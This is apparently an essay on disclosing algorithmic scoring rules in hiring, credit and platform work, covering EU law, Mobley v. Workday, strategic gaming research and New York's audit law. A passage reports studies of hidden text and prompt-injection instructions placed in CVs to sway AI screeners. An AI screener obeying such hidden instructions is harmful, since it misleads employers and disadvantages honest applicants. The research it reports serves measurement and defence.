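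Workday, an American supplier of personnel software, sells a similar feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Each customer can switch the feature on or off. Workday may have built the model itself, whereas the example includes a separate developer.

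| | Inputs | Weights | Threshold | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | At most, the text its model receives | The numbers inside the model, which don't show how much a forklift licence counts | No | General tests, perhaps none on CVs |
| Screening vendor | Which parts of a CV the product uses | Its own formula, but not exactly how the model recognises a skill | Where "fair" ends and "low" begins | Its own tests |
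| Employer | The advertisement and the CVs | Only what the vendor tells it | Which labels its recruiters skip | What the vendor shares, plus its own hiring records |
| Applicant | Her own CV | No | No | No |

The vendor and the employer each set part of the threshold. Suppose the vendor labels scores below 40 as "low" and the employer tells its recruiters to skip anyone with that label. An applicant scores 38 because the model missed her forklift licence. The employer can tell her it skipped her CV because of the label, but it doesn't know she was two points short. The vendor can look up her score but may not know that this employer skips low-rated CVs. If a software update moves the boundary to 45, the employer will skip more people without changing its own rule, and perhaps without noticing.

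Testing for discrimination is also hard when the data is split between companies. A tester needs the scores, the applicants' age, sex or ethnicity, and preferably the outcome of each application. The vendor produces the scores and the employer records the outcomes, but possibly neither has asked applicants about their ethnicity. The vendor can run invented CVs through the product, as researchers do, but that won't show what happened to real applicants.

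### What the AI Act requires from vendors and employers

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as "product safety legislation at heart". The Act therefore requires information about an AI system to accompany the product, as a manual comes with a forklift truck. Most of these duties won't apply to hiring and lending until December 2027.

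Article 11 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the vendor to write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk product. It must cover the system's general logic, its training data, signed test reports and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last item is close to what Article 9 of the Directive requires platforms to tell couriers. But the vendor only has to keep the documentation and show it to the authorities on request, so neither the employer nor the applicant has a right to see it.

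Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor to give the employer instructions that state the product's purpose, accuracy and known risks and explain how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the product works for particular groups of people. They don't have to include the model's weights. Developers of general-purpose models have a similar duty to inform vendors who build on those models.

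Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system on its staff, it must inform them and their representatives. It must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to help decide about them, but it need not disclose the factors, the threshold or the test results. If an applicant asks for an explanation under Article 86, the employer will have to find one in the instructions or ask the vendor.

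Article 27 of the AI Act also requires lenders, unlike most private employers, to assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it to evaluate creditworthiness. They must report the results to the market surveillance authority but don't have to show them to borrowers.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Vendor | Authorities, on request |
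| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Vendor | Employer; also the public, through the register |
| Entry in the EU register | Vendor | Anyone |
| Notice that the system is in use (Article 26) | Employer | Applicant |
| Rights assessment (Article 27) | Lenders, some insurers and public bodies | Authority |

The public register may be more useful to applicants than the employer's notice. Vendors must list their high-risk products there, along with the instructions and a concise description of the inputs and "operating logic". But applicants can only look up a product if they know its name, which the notice may leave out. Private employers also don't have to register the products they use. Requiring the notice to link to the register entry would cost employers almost nothing.

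An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs, instead of buying a recruitment product from a vendor, could have more legal duties. Article 25 of the AI Act treats a company as the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer might then have to write technical documentation for a model it didn't build.

### When a platform buys its software

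Platforms buy software too, for example to check identities or detect fraud. Under recital 55 of the Directive, a platform's obligations stay the same if an outside company runs the system on its behalf. If our courier's platform had bought the fraud program that flagged her, the platform would still have to state the program's main parameters and give reasons for the suspension. If a contractor refused to reveal the parameters, the platform would have to find another contractor to comply with the law.

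The Commission's commentary on the 2021 draft of the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021), predicts that under the AI Act platforms will have the information they need to use high-risk systems lawfully. That seems optimistic, because the instructions under the Act's Article 13 may not state the relative importance of each parameter. A platform that buys its software should therefore ask for that information in the contract.

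If recital 55 applied to all employers, the warehouse company would have to tell applicants the main parameters behind the vendor's labels. It could hardly get that information from the vendor by negotiating alone. Workday, for example, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), so it has little reason to rewrite a contract for one of them. But if every European customer needed the same information, a vendor would have to supply it or lose them all. The vendor could describe the parameters once, and each employer would add which labels its recruiters skip.

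Employers could fairly object to having to answer for vendors' statements that they can't check. Lawmakers could make the vendor liable for the accuracy of the information it supplies and still let applicants send every question to the employer. If applicants couldn't do that, they would have to work out which company could answer each question, probably after the employer had hired someone else.

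Recital 55 would suit credit scoring less well. It covers contractors that process data on a platform's behalf, while a credit bureau calculates scores for its own business and sells them to many lenders. The SCHUFA ruling partly addresses this difference, since it can bring the bureau itself under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Trade secrets

Companies that score people often call their methods trade secrets, as SCHUFA, Uber and Ola did. Article 9 of the Directive contains no exception for trade secrets, and Article 21 lets courts order a platform to produce confidential information as evidence. A platform therefore can't leave the acceptance rate out of its notice by calling it confidential, though it can still keep the exact formula secret.

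The Platform-to-Business Regulation protects companies more explicitly. Under its Article 5, marketplaces and search engines don't have to disclose their algorithms, and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets continues to apply. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Platform Work Directive seems to have taken a similar approach. Under its preamble, platforms would not have had to reveal in detail how their systems work, or other detailed data containing commercial secrets, but they could not have withheld all information for that reason. The final Directive's recital on these notices has no such passage.

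The trade-secrets directive should not allow a platform to withhold the main parameters, since it treats a disclosure as lawful where EU or national law requires it. Platforms have more room to refuse when they consult workers' representatives under Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive. Those consultations follow the 2002 directive on informing employees, which binds representatives to confidentiality and lets a company withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm it.

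A vendor has a better case for secrecy than a platform. A rival that copied Glovo's dispatch formula would still need couriers and restaurants, but a screening vendor's formula may be most of what it sells. Vendors also want to protect their customer lists. When applicants suing Workday proposed to choose from a list of all the employers that used its services, the company objected that this could have "significant implications" for its competitive position, HR Dive reported in August 2025. The judge accepted that publishing the list could do harm, so she let Workday give the names of employers that had enabled its AI features to an outside administrator, who would check which applicants could join the case.

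Lawmakers could treat technical documents the same way. A regulator, a court or an expert bound to secrecy can examine a formula and its test reports without passing them to a competitor. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep such information confidential, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling takes a similar approach to individual explanations.

Secrecy is harder to justify for a short list of main factors. A rival cannot copy a product just by learning that it counts matching skills more than years of experience. If the product is a simple points table, the weights reveal nearly all of it, but disclosing them need not ruin the business. SCHUFA shows people the points behind their scores and still sells those scores to lenders.

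### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and that all of them rejected him (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He and other applicants argue that the tools disadvantage Black, female, older and disabled people. Workday replies that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

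The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She let the case continue under the theory of disparate impact, which holds that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. She also found it plausible that Workday could be liable even though it wasn't the employer, because its customers had allegedly delegated part of hiring to its software.

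In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Two months later she extended the group to people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product that Workday acquired after Mobley sued (HR Dive). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July the court denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

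On 14 September 2026, the applicants asked for permission to bring a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

The case has made public some facts that applicants could not have learned from a rejection email. Workday described the labels that Candidate Skills Match produces and explained that the three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data. According to the plaintiffs' account of testimony from a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million job offers.

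The applicants have had less success obtaining test results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet" (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*), so a vendor can advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret.

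The same ruling left the applicants with no easy way to get data on who was rejected. Under Workday's contracts, customers own their data, so the court would not order Workday to produce it. Some of those customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday. The court did order Workday to hand over reports it had prepared for federal anti-discrimination agencies, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

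After almost four years, the two sides still disagree about whether the software scored most of these applicants. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny). That comparison is weak evidence because the applicants are not a random sample, and people who join such a lawsuit have probably had little luck anywhere. With a notice like the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, each applicant would have known at the time that the employer was using such a system.

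Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the ruling on evidence. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate a contractual right to their scoring data and the vendor's bias tests. If the vendor agreed to these terms, the records would help an employer explain its decisions. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies test for bias under their lawyers' direction, so that the results stay privileged.

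That advice would be of limited use under the AI Act, because a vendor must include its test reports in the technical documentation and show them to the authorities on request. Showing them to the authorities may also weaken the vendor's position in American courts. One reason the judge gave for protecting Workday's data was that the company had never submitted it to a regulator.

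## How people respond to a disclosed rule

Vendors keep their formulas secret from rivals, but companies that score people also worry that those people will game a published rule. Uber told the Amsterdam court that drivers could commit fraud just below a published limit, and a lender could make much the same argument about its pass mark. The risk depends largely on what the rule measures. Publishing the rule can help both sides if the easiest way to raise a score is also something the company wants people to do, but if another way is easier, people will find it.

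### Two ways to gain five points

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model, in which a person changes a measured feature when the gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of the change. Someone with features x picks the new features u that maximise f(u) − c(x, u), where f(u) is the value of the decision and c(x, u) is the cost of changing x to u. If several changes would lead to the same decision, she chooses the one with the lowest cost.

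Suppose a lender's pass mark is 600 points and an applicant has 596. The loan would save her €450 compared with the next-best offer. She can gain five points by repaying €400 of her credit-card debt, which lowers her risk of default from 12% to 9%. She can also gain five points by taking out a second card with a €20 fee. The lender gives points for a second card because past borrowers who had one defaulted less often, but getting one now doesn't lower her risk.

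Both changes are worth making, even if she counts the €400 as a cost and ignores that she will owe €400 less. But the card leaves her €430 better off and the repayment only €50, so she gets the card. The lender can change her choice by changing how much weight it gives the card.

| Points for a second card | Her cheapest way to pass | Her gain after costs | Her risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
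| 5 | Take the card | €430 | 12% |
| 3 | Repay €400 | €50 | 9% |
| 0 | Repay €400 | €50 | 9% |

If the card is worth three points, it no longer lifts her past the cutoff, though it would still do so for someone two points short. If it is worth zero, it helps nobody qualify, but the lender loses information that helped predict default when nobody was trying to exploit it.

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) calls a change like the repayment "improvement" and a change like the card "gaming", and assumes that improvement usually takes more effort. Publishing a rule can therefore lead people to game it instead of improving. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same distinction between features that cause good outcomes and features that merely accompany them. According to Wang and Fielbaum's summary of the result, publishing the rule often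 benefits the company but not necessarily the people it judges, who bear the burden of making the changes.

### Evidence from borrowers and phone users

Disclosure can improve behaviour when the measure is hard to fake. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Those who received messages saying they could look up their credit score made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. The messages publicised the score rather than the formula, so this is only indirect evidence about publishing a rule. Still, paying on time is what lenders want and also what counts most in a FICO score.

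Lenders in Kenya use apps to judge people partly by their phone use, such as how many calls they make, which is much easier to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app and tested it on 1,557 people. They could not legally make loans, so they offered rewards instead, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from someone's phone use that they had a high income. Some participants learned how the rule worked.

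Disclosure cut the predictive performance of standard models by an average of 23%. The researchers had measured how easily people could change each habit by paying them to change it. For each extra US cent per action, participants sent about 25 more texts a week but made only about one more weekend call to someone outside their contacts. They could change outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones, and a simple average more easily than the variation in call lengths. Disclosure cut the performance of a rule adjusted for these differences by only about 8%.

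The predictions behind those percentages were often weak, since phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income. But the experiment shows that a company can publish its rule and limit the damage by relying less on whatever people can easily change.

### What a secret rule costs the people it judges

A lender might prefer to keep the second card at five points and raise the pass mark to 605. If everyone knows the rule, this works fairly well. The applicant with 596 points now has to repay the €400 and get the card. Doing both costs her €420 and still leaves her slightly better off. But if the rule is secret, a borrower with 602 points and one card, who would have passed before, may be refused because she doesn't know the lender expects her to get a second.

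Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the lender's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. The difference can be negative, in which case the lender makes fewer errors by keeping the rule secret.

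Keeping the rule secret clearly made the lender's decisions less accurate in a test on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six facts, such as the amount they asked for, and guessed the rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had few results to learn from, and by about four even when they had 4,096. When applicants had little information, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

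In a simulation of loan applicants on Prosper who were not told the lending rule, some spent money on changes they did not need, and one turned an approval into a refusal by changing the wrong thing. Secrecy hurt people with few friends on the site most, because they had fewer results to learn from. The size of the effect may not carry over to a bank, because the researchers simulated the applicants' behaviour and treated Prosper's own risk scores as the truth. Poorly connected borrowers would probably still be at a disadvantage there, because well-connected ones can ask people who know how lenders work.

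Changing a secret rule frequently may not help either. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules instead. In one result, secrecy multiplies the upper limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people still give to older rules. At γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but it describes the familiar problem of people following outdated advice.

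A company can also disclose only part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can sometimes help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people do the same. Article 9 of the Directive leaves some room for this because it requires platforms to disclose the main parameters but not the formulas. Uber gave a partial explanation of this kind when it named the ratio to the third Amsterdam driver but withheld the limit.

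### Simulated drivers who read the rules

In October 2026, Wang and Fielbaum tested disclosure at the Directive's level of detail in simulations where language models took the place of drivers. Each model tried to maximise one driver's net income. It could accept or reject passengers, accept or decline the platform's paid offers to move to another part of the city, or move there unpaid. The models received the rules, in six plain-language paragraphs, in only half of the simulations.

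The platform used one of two policies to decide where to send idle drivers. Under the reactive policy, it counted the passengers it had just failed to serve in each zone and sent one driver per passenger, with as little travel as possible. Under the forecasting policy, it predicted demand for the next half hour and paid a driver to move only if it expected the move to bring in more commission than it cost.

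The researchers first ran a small simulation of three zones and ten drivers with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and a much cheaper one called Jev, which chooses from a list of options. Both models answered every question correctly in a comprehension test on the rules. The researchers then simulated a day in Manhattan with 500 drivers, all run by Jev, and 52,461 trip requests based on taxi records from March 2016.

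| Change in Manhattan after disclosure | Reactive policy | Forecasting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to move that drivers accepted | From 22% to 75% | From 19% to 73% |
| Platform's payments for moves, per day | +$3,430 | +$620 |
| Platform's commission, per day | −$1,990 | +$950 |
| Platform's profit | −3.7% | +0.2% |
| Each driver's income, per day | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |
| Share of requests served | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |

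The share of offers that drivers declined fell from about 80% to about 25% under both policies, but only the reactive policy lost money. Before disclosure, drivers declined most of its offers, but about 930 times a day they then drove to the suggested place anyway, without pay. Once they understood the offers, they took the payment. Almost half of the extra payments came after eight in the evening, when the policy was still sending drivers to zones where the rush was ending. The forecasting policy made about half as many offers and paid about half as much for each, so higher acceptance could add little to its costs.

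The drivers did exactly what the platform was offering to pay for, so "gaming" seems the wrong word. The platform had been saving money because the drivers didn't understand the offer. The drivers gained little from disclosure, since their incomes changed by less than 1% under either policy.

The 3.7% loss may also depend on which language model acts for the drivers. In the small model, disclosure reduced the reactive platform's profit with Jev but raised it with Claude Haiku, because Haiku had been making many more unpaid moves, some of them wasteful. Disclosure raised the forecasting platform's profit with both language models. The advantage of the forecasting policy is therefore better established than the size of the reactive policy's loss.

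Wang and Fielbaum also ran fleets in which only some drivers used a language model and the rest obeyed every instruction. When 100 drivers used a language model under the reactive policy, each of them earned $20.80 a day more than if everyone had obeyed. Disclosure cut that gain to $7.10. The obedient drivers lost a few dollars a day with or without disclosure, because the drivers with a language model took some of their fares. Under the forecasting policy both groups gained, since the drivers with a language model mostly found passengers whom nobody would otherwise have served.

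Simulations like this can show whether a notice gives a self-interested reader a reason to do something harmful. The Manhattan simulation cost about 23 cents per 1,000 decisions, so a platform could afford to test its notice before publishing it. Simulations like this can't show how many human drivers would read or understand a six-paragraph notice. The researchers did not try to imitate people, who get tired, avoid streets where they feel unsafe and want to finish near home. They also kept passengers' requests fixed, so no simulated passenger gave up on a ride because the fare was too high.

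If many drivers used the same model, they might also crowd into the same places. In the evening, disclosure roughly doubled a measure of how often drivers in the same zone made the same move. The increase didn't hurt the forecasting policy, but the researchers could not tell whether it added to the reactive policy's losses.

The most important omissions are that the simulated drivers remembered only a short recent history and couldn't go offline, so they couldn't try the best-known trick that real drivers use against a pricing rule.

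### Drivers who log off together

*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes a report that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together for a minute or two several times a night. The apparent shortage of drivers raised fares, and the drivers then came back online to collect the higher fares.

The fare formula in Wang and Fielbaum's simulation shows why this can work. It raises fares by the share of recent requests that the available drivers could not cover. With 20 requests and 20 drivers, a $20 trip costs $20. If ten drivers log off, half the requests cannot be covered, so the fare rises by half to $30. If the ten return before the next price update, all 20 drivers can take trips at the higher fare. Passengers pay the extra $10, and some will decide not to travel.

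Yu, Ma and Wierman show that such log-offs can be an equilibrium, meaning that no driver would gain by staying online while the others log off, and that a price floor removes this equilibrium. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, found that even the most basic form of surge pricing creates an incentive to log off. Delays in updating prices may strengthen it, because drivers can return while the surge lasts. According to Wang and Fielbaum, the paper also documented unusual shortages at 137 locations around the world. These shortages don't prove that drivers arranged them, but together with the airport report they suggest that the practice was not confined to one city.

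Drivers worked all this out without a legal right to know the rule. A notice under Article 9 would tell newcomers that fares rise when few drivers are available, which might lead more of them to log off together, but experienced drivers already know. To stop this, the platform would do better to change the pricing rule than to keep it secret. Whether it should is a separate question, because logging off together to get better pay is close to a strike.

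### Keywords and hidden text in CVs

Applicants also try to beat software whose rules they can't see. Some added invisible keywords to their CVs long before employers used language models, and hidden instructions for chatbots became popular in 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs and found hidden text of this kind in about 1%. In more than 90% of those CVs, the hidden text only added skills, experience or similar material and contained no instructions. In the set of CVs that went back furthest, the share with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The staffing company ManpowerGroup reports hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, though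 it told The Independent that the share of all its CVs was probably in single digits.

Applicants as a group can't gain from hiding text in their CVs. In an experiment in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), inserted self-praise improved a CV's ranking when few applicants used it, but the benefit collapsed when most did. Employers can also detect hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what the software extracts.

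Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that just knowing an AI will assess them leads people to present themselves as more analytical, because they expect it to favour analytical traits. Publishing the rule could at least correct such guesses. But if the rule rewards wording, applicants can use a language model to work every published criterion into a CV within seconds.

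*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) shows who loses when a measure of this kind stops working. The paper studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers used to treat a carefully tailored application as a sign of ability. Before language models spread, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $26. Once anyone could produce a tailored application without effort, employers could learn little about the applicant from it. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market. Employers gained less than 1%, because the lower wages they paid roughly made up for hiring less able workers.

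An employer can make a disclosed rule harder to game by choosing criteria that it can check. Any applicant can mention forklifts in an application, but getting a forklift licence takes training, and the employer can ask to see the licence. Disclosing that the system looks for a licence might even lead some applicants to get one.

### Platform work, credit and hiring compared

| | Platform work | Credit | Hiring |
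|---|---|---|---|
| How often people face the rule | Dozens of times a day | Rarely for any one loan, but a credit bureau keeps scoring them | Once per vacancy, though some people apply for more than 100 jobs |
| Cheap to change | Being online, accepting or refusing a job | The number of cards, phone use | Wording, keywords |
| Costly to change | A long record of completed jobs | Years of payments, debt | Experience, licences |
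| Who bears the loss from gaming | The platform, passengers and other couriers | The lender, then other borrowers through higher rates | Mostly other applicants, especially the ablest |

The more often people face a rule, the less secrecy protects it. A courier can refuse a few jobs, see how her offers change, and tell her colleagues. Much of couriers' response to a disclosed rule isn't gaming, because a courier who raises her acceptance rate by taking more jobs is doing what the platform wants. The argument for secrecy is stronger for fraud limits, where a small change in behaviour can hide a large loss.

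Job applicants have fewer chances to experiment, so they would learn more from a published rule. Employers also have less reason than other applicants to guard against gaming. An employer may never notice that it hired a slightly weaker candidate, but the person who should have got the job loses it. Lenders, by contrast, see defaults in their accounts, so they have a strong reason to replace a measure that has stopped working.

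The timing of disclosure matters in all three settings because real changes usually take longer than cosmetic ones. If an applicant first sees the criteria on the day she applies, she can rewrite her CV but can't get a forklift licence. A borrower who learns the rule a week before she needs a loan can open a second card more easily than she can find €400. Article 9 requires only that applicants receive the notice before the selection starts. An employer or lender that published its rule months earlier would give people time to meet it honestly.

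## Compliance and measured effects

People can respond to a rule only if the company publishes it. Where the law already required disclosure, many companies published little, published late, or decided the law did not apply to them. The best evidence comes from New York City's law on hiring software and two Italian decisions against Foodinho, Glovo's local subsidiary.

### New York City's bias audits

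Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have them tested every year by an independent auditor. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but employers do not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

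The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 800 people apply for a job and the software puts 316 of them forward, the overall selection rate is 39.5%.

| Group | Applicants | Put forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 300 | 126 | 42% | 1.00 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.95 |
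| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.71 |

Women's ratio would be 0.98 if the auditor compared only the sexes, and Black applicants' ratio would be 0.85 if he compared only the races. The problem appears only when he compares combinations of sex and race, as the law requires.

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, an employer whose audit reveals a disparity has no further duty under the law. It could post the table above and keep using the software, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Illinois, by contrast, has combined a duty to give notice with a ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

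### How employers could exempt themselves

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%. It needs an audit because the score has the largest weight. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 34%, the interview 35% and experience 31%. Few employers write down such percentages, and applicants can't see them. A recruiter might sincerely say that the interview matters most, even if the software's score determines who gets one.

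For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the findings and contacted the employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

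The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided its use was exempt, or might send notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

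Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a bad audit could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

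The reports also left out a fifth of the impact ratios because the groups were too small. Auditors may omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and most of the missing figures concerned indigenous people. Omitting small groups avoids misleading percentages based on a handful of applicants, but the audit then can't detect discrimination against those groups.

Disclosure increased somewhat. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024, still few for a city with so many large employers.

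### The Comptroller's review and the changes in 2026

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

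A complaint system was always likely to work badly here, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected her.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has also gained money and staff and become generally more aggressive, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It is too early to say how much of that effort will go toward policing hiring software. Better inspections would catch employers that post defective audits but would do less about employers that can truthfully say the score was only their second most important criterion.

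### Two decisions against Foodinho

In June 2021, the Italian data-protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Among other failings, the company had not told riders how its system worked and had no procedure for obtaining human intervention, according to Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023).

The authority investigated the company again after Sebastian Galassi, one of its riders, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. When an employee closed his account, the system automatically sent it a deactivation message, which the company called a mistake. Inspectors visited several times between December 2022 and July 2023, and their findings appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

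Riders booked their shifts on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and those with a higher "excellence score" could book first. The score covered the last 28 days of activity. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45% of the score, customer ratings for 33%, work at the busiest times for 17%, and missed shifts for 5%. Other cities used different weights.

These percentages would have been a good start for a notice, but riders would also have needed to know how Foodinho scaled each factor. It stretched the factor to fit the range of riders' values in the city, so if the lowest was 4 and the highest was 5, they became 0 and 5. The customer factor's 33% weight was accurate with or without this stretching, but with it, a drop from 5 to 4.5 lowered a Florence rider's weighted total by 0.83 points instead of 0.17. The company then stretched the total in the same way.

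The 2022 decree that unions used against Foodinho in court also required the company, from August 2022, to explain its automated systems to riders before they started work. Foodinho first issued this notice in May 2023, although 7,405 riders had joined by the end of December 2022. Its privacy notice stated that the company made no automated decisions and created no profiles. The May 2023 notice left out the systems' logic and main parameters, among other things. A revised version from February 2024 added some information but still left out the systems' accuracy. In it, the company also denied any risk of discrimination, three months after a court in Palermo had ruled that three of the score's four criteria were discriminatory.

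Foodinho argued that people reviewed its decisions to close accounts, and it submitted an expert report as evidence. The inspectors found that the report included only closures linked to an employee's email address, so it would have missed any account that the software had closed by itself. The company had also said that it never closed accounts because riders refused work, but its records listed "reassignments", meaning refused or returned orders, as a reason for closure.

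A regulator could discover this only by examining the database. Riders could not contest a bad rating effectively, because they saw how many negative ratings they had but not which orders the ratings were for.

The authority found that Foodinho had made no significant change to its handling of riders' data since the 2021 order. It fined the company €5 million and gave it 90 more days to make the changes. Foodinho said it would not contest the decision and would pay the reduced amount, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Prompt payment halves the fine, to about €68 for each of the 36,545 active riders.

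### Works councils and drivers' own records

Spain has fewer publicly visible results. Companies don't have to publish what they have told works councils since 2021, and the councils must keep confidential material secret. The known results are mostly agreements on procedure, such as the joint committee at Just Eat. There seems to be no systematic count of how many councils have asked for parameters, how many received them, or whether any employer changed a formula as a result. Spain's experience is therefore weak evidence for either side.

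Drivers have learned more about their pay by pooling records. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had requested their own data under the GDPR. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. An individual driver could see that a fare seemed low, but needed other drivers' records to establish that Uber was keeping more.

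The United States has no general right of this kind. After the delivery company Shipt replaced a simple pay formula with one it did not explain, workers sent screenshots of their pay to a text-message service built by Dan Calacci, then a researcher at MIT. The screenshots showed that about 40% of the participants were earning less under the new formula.

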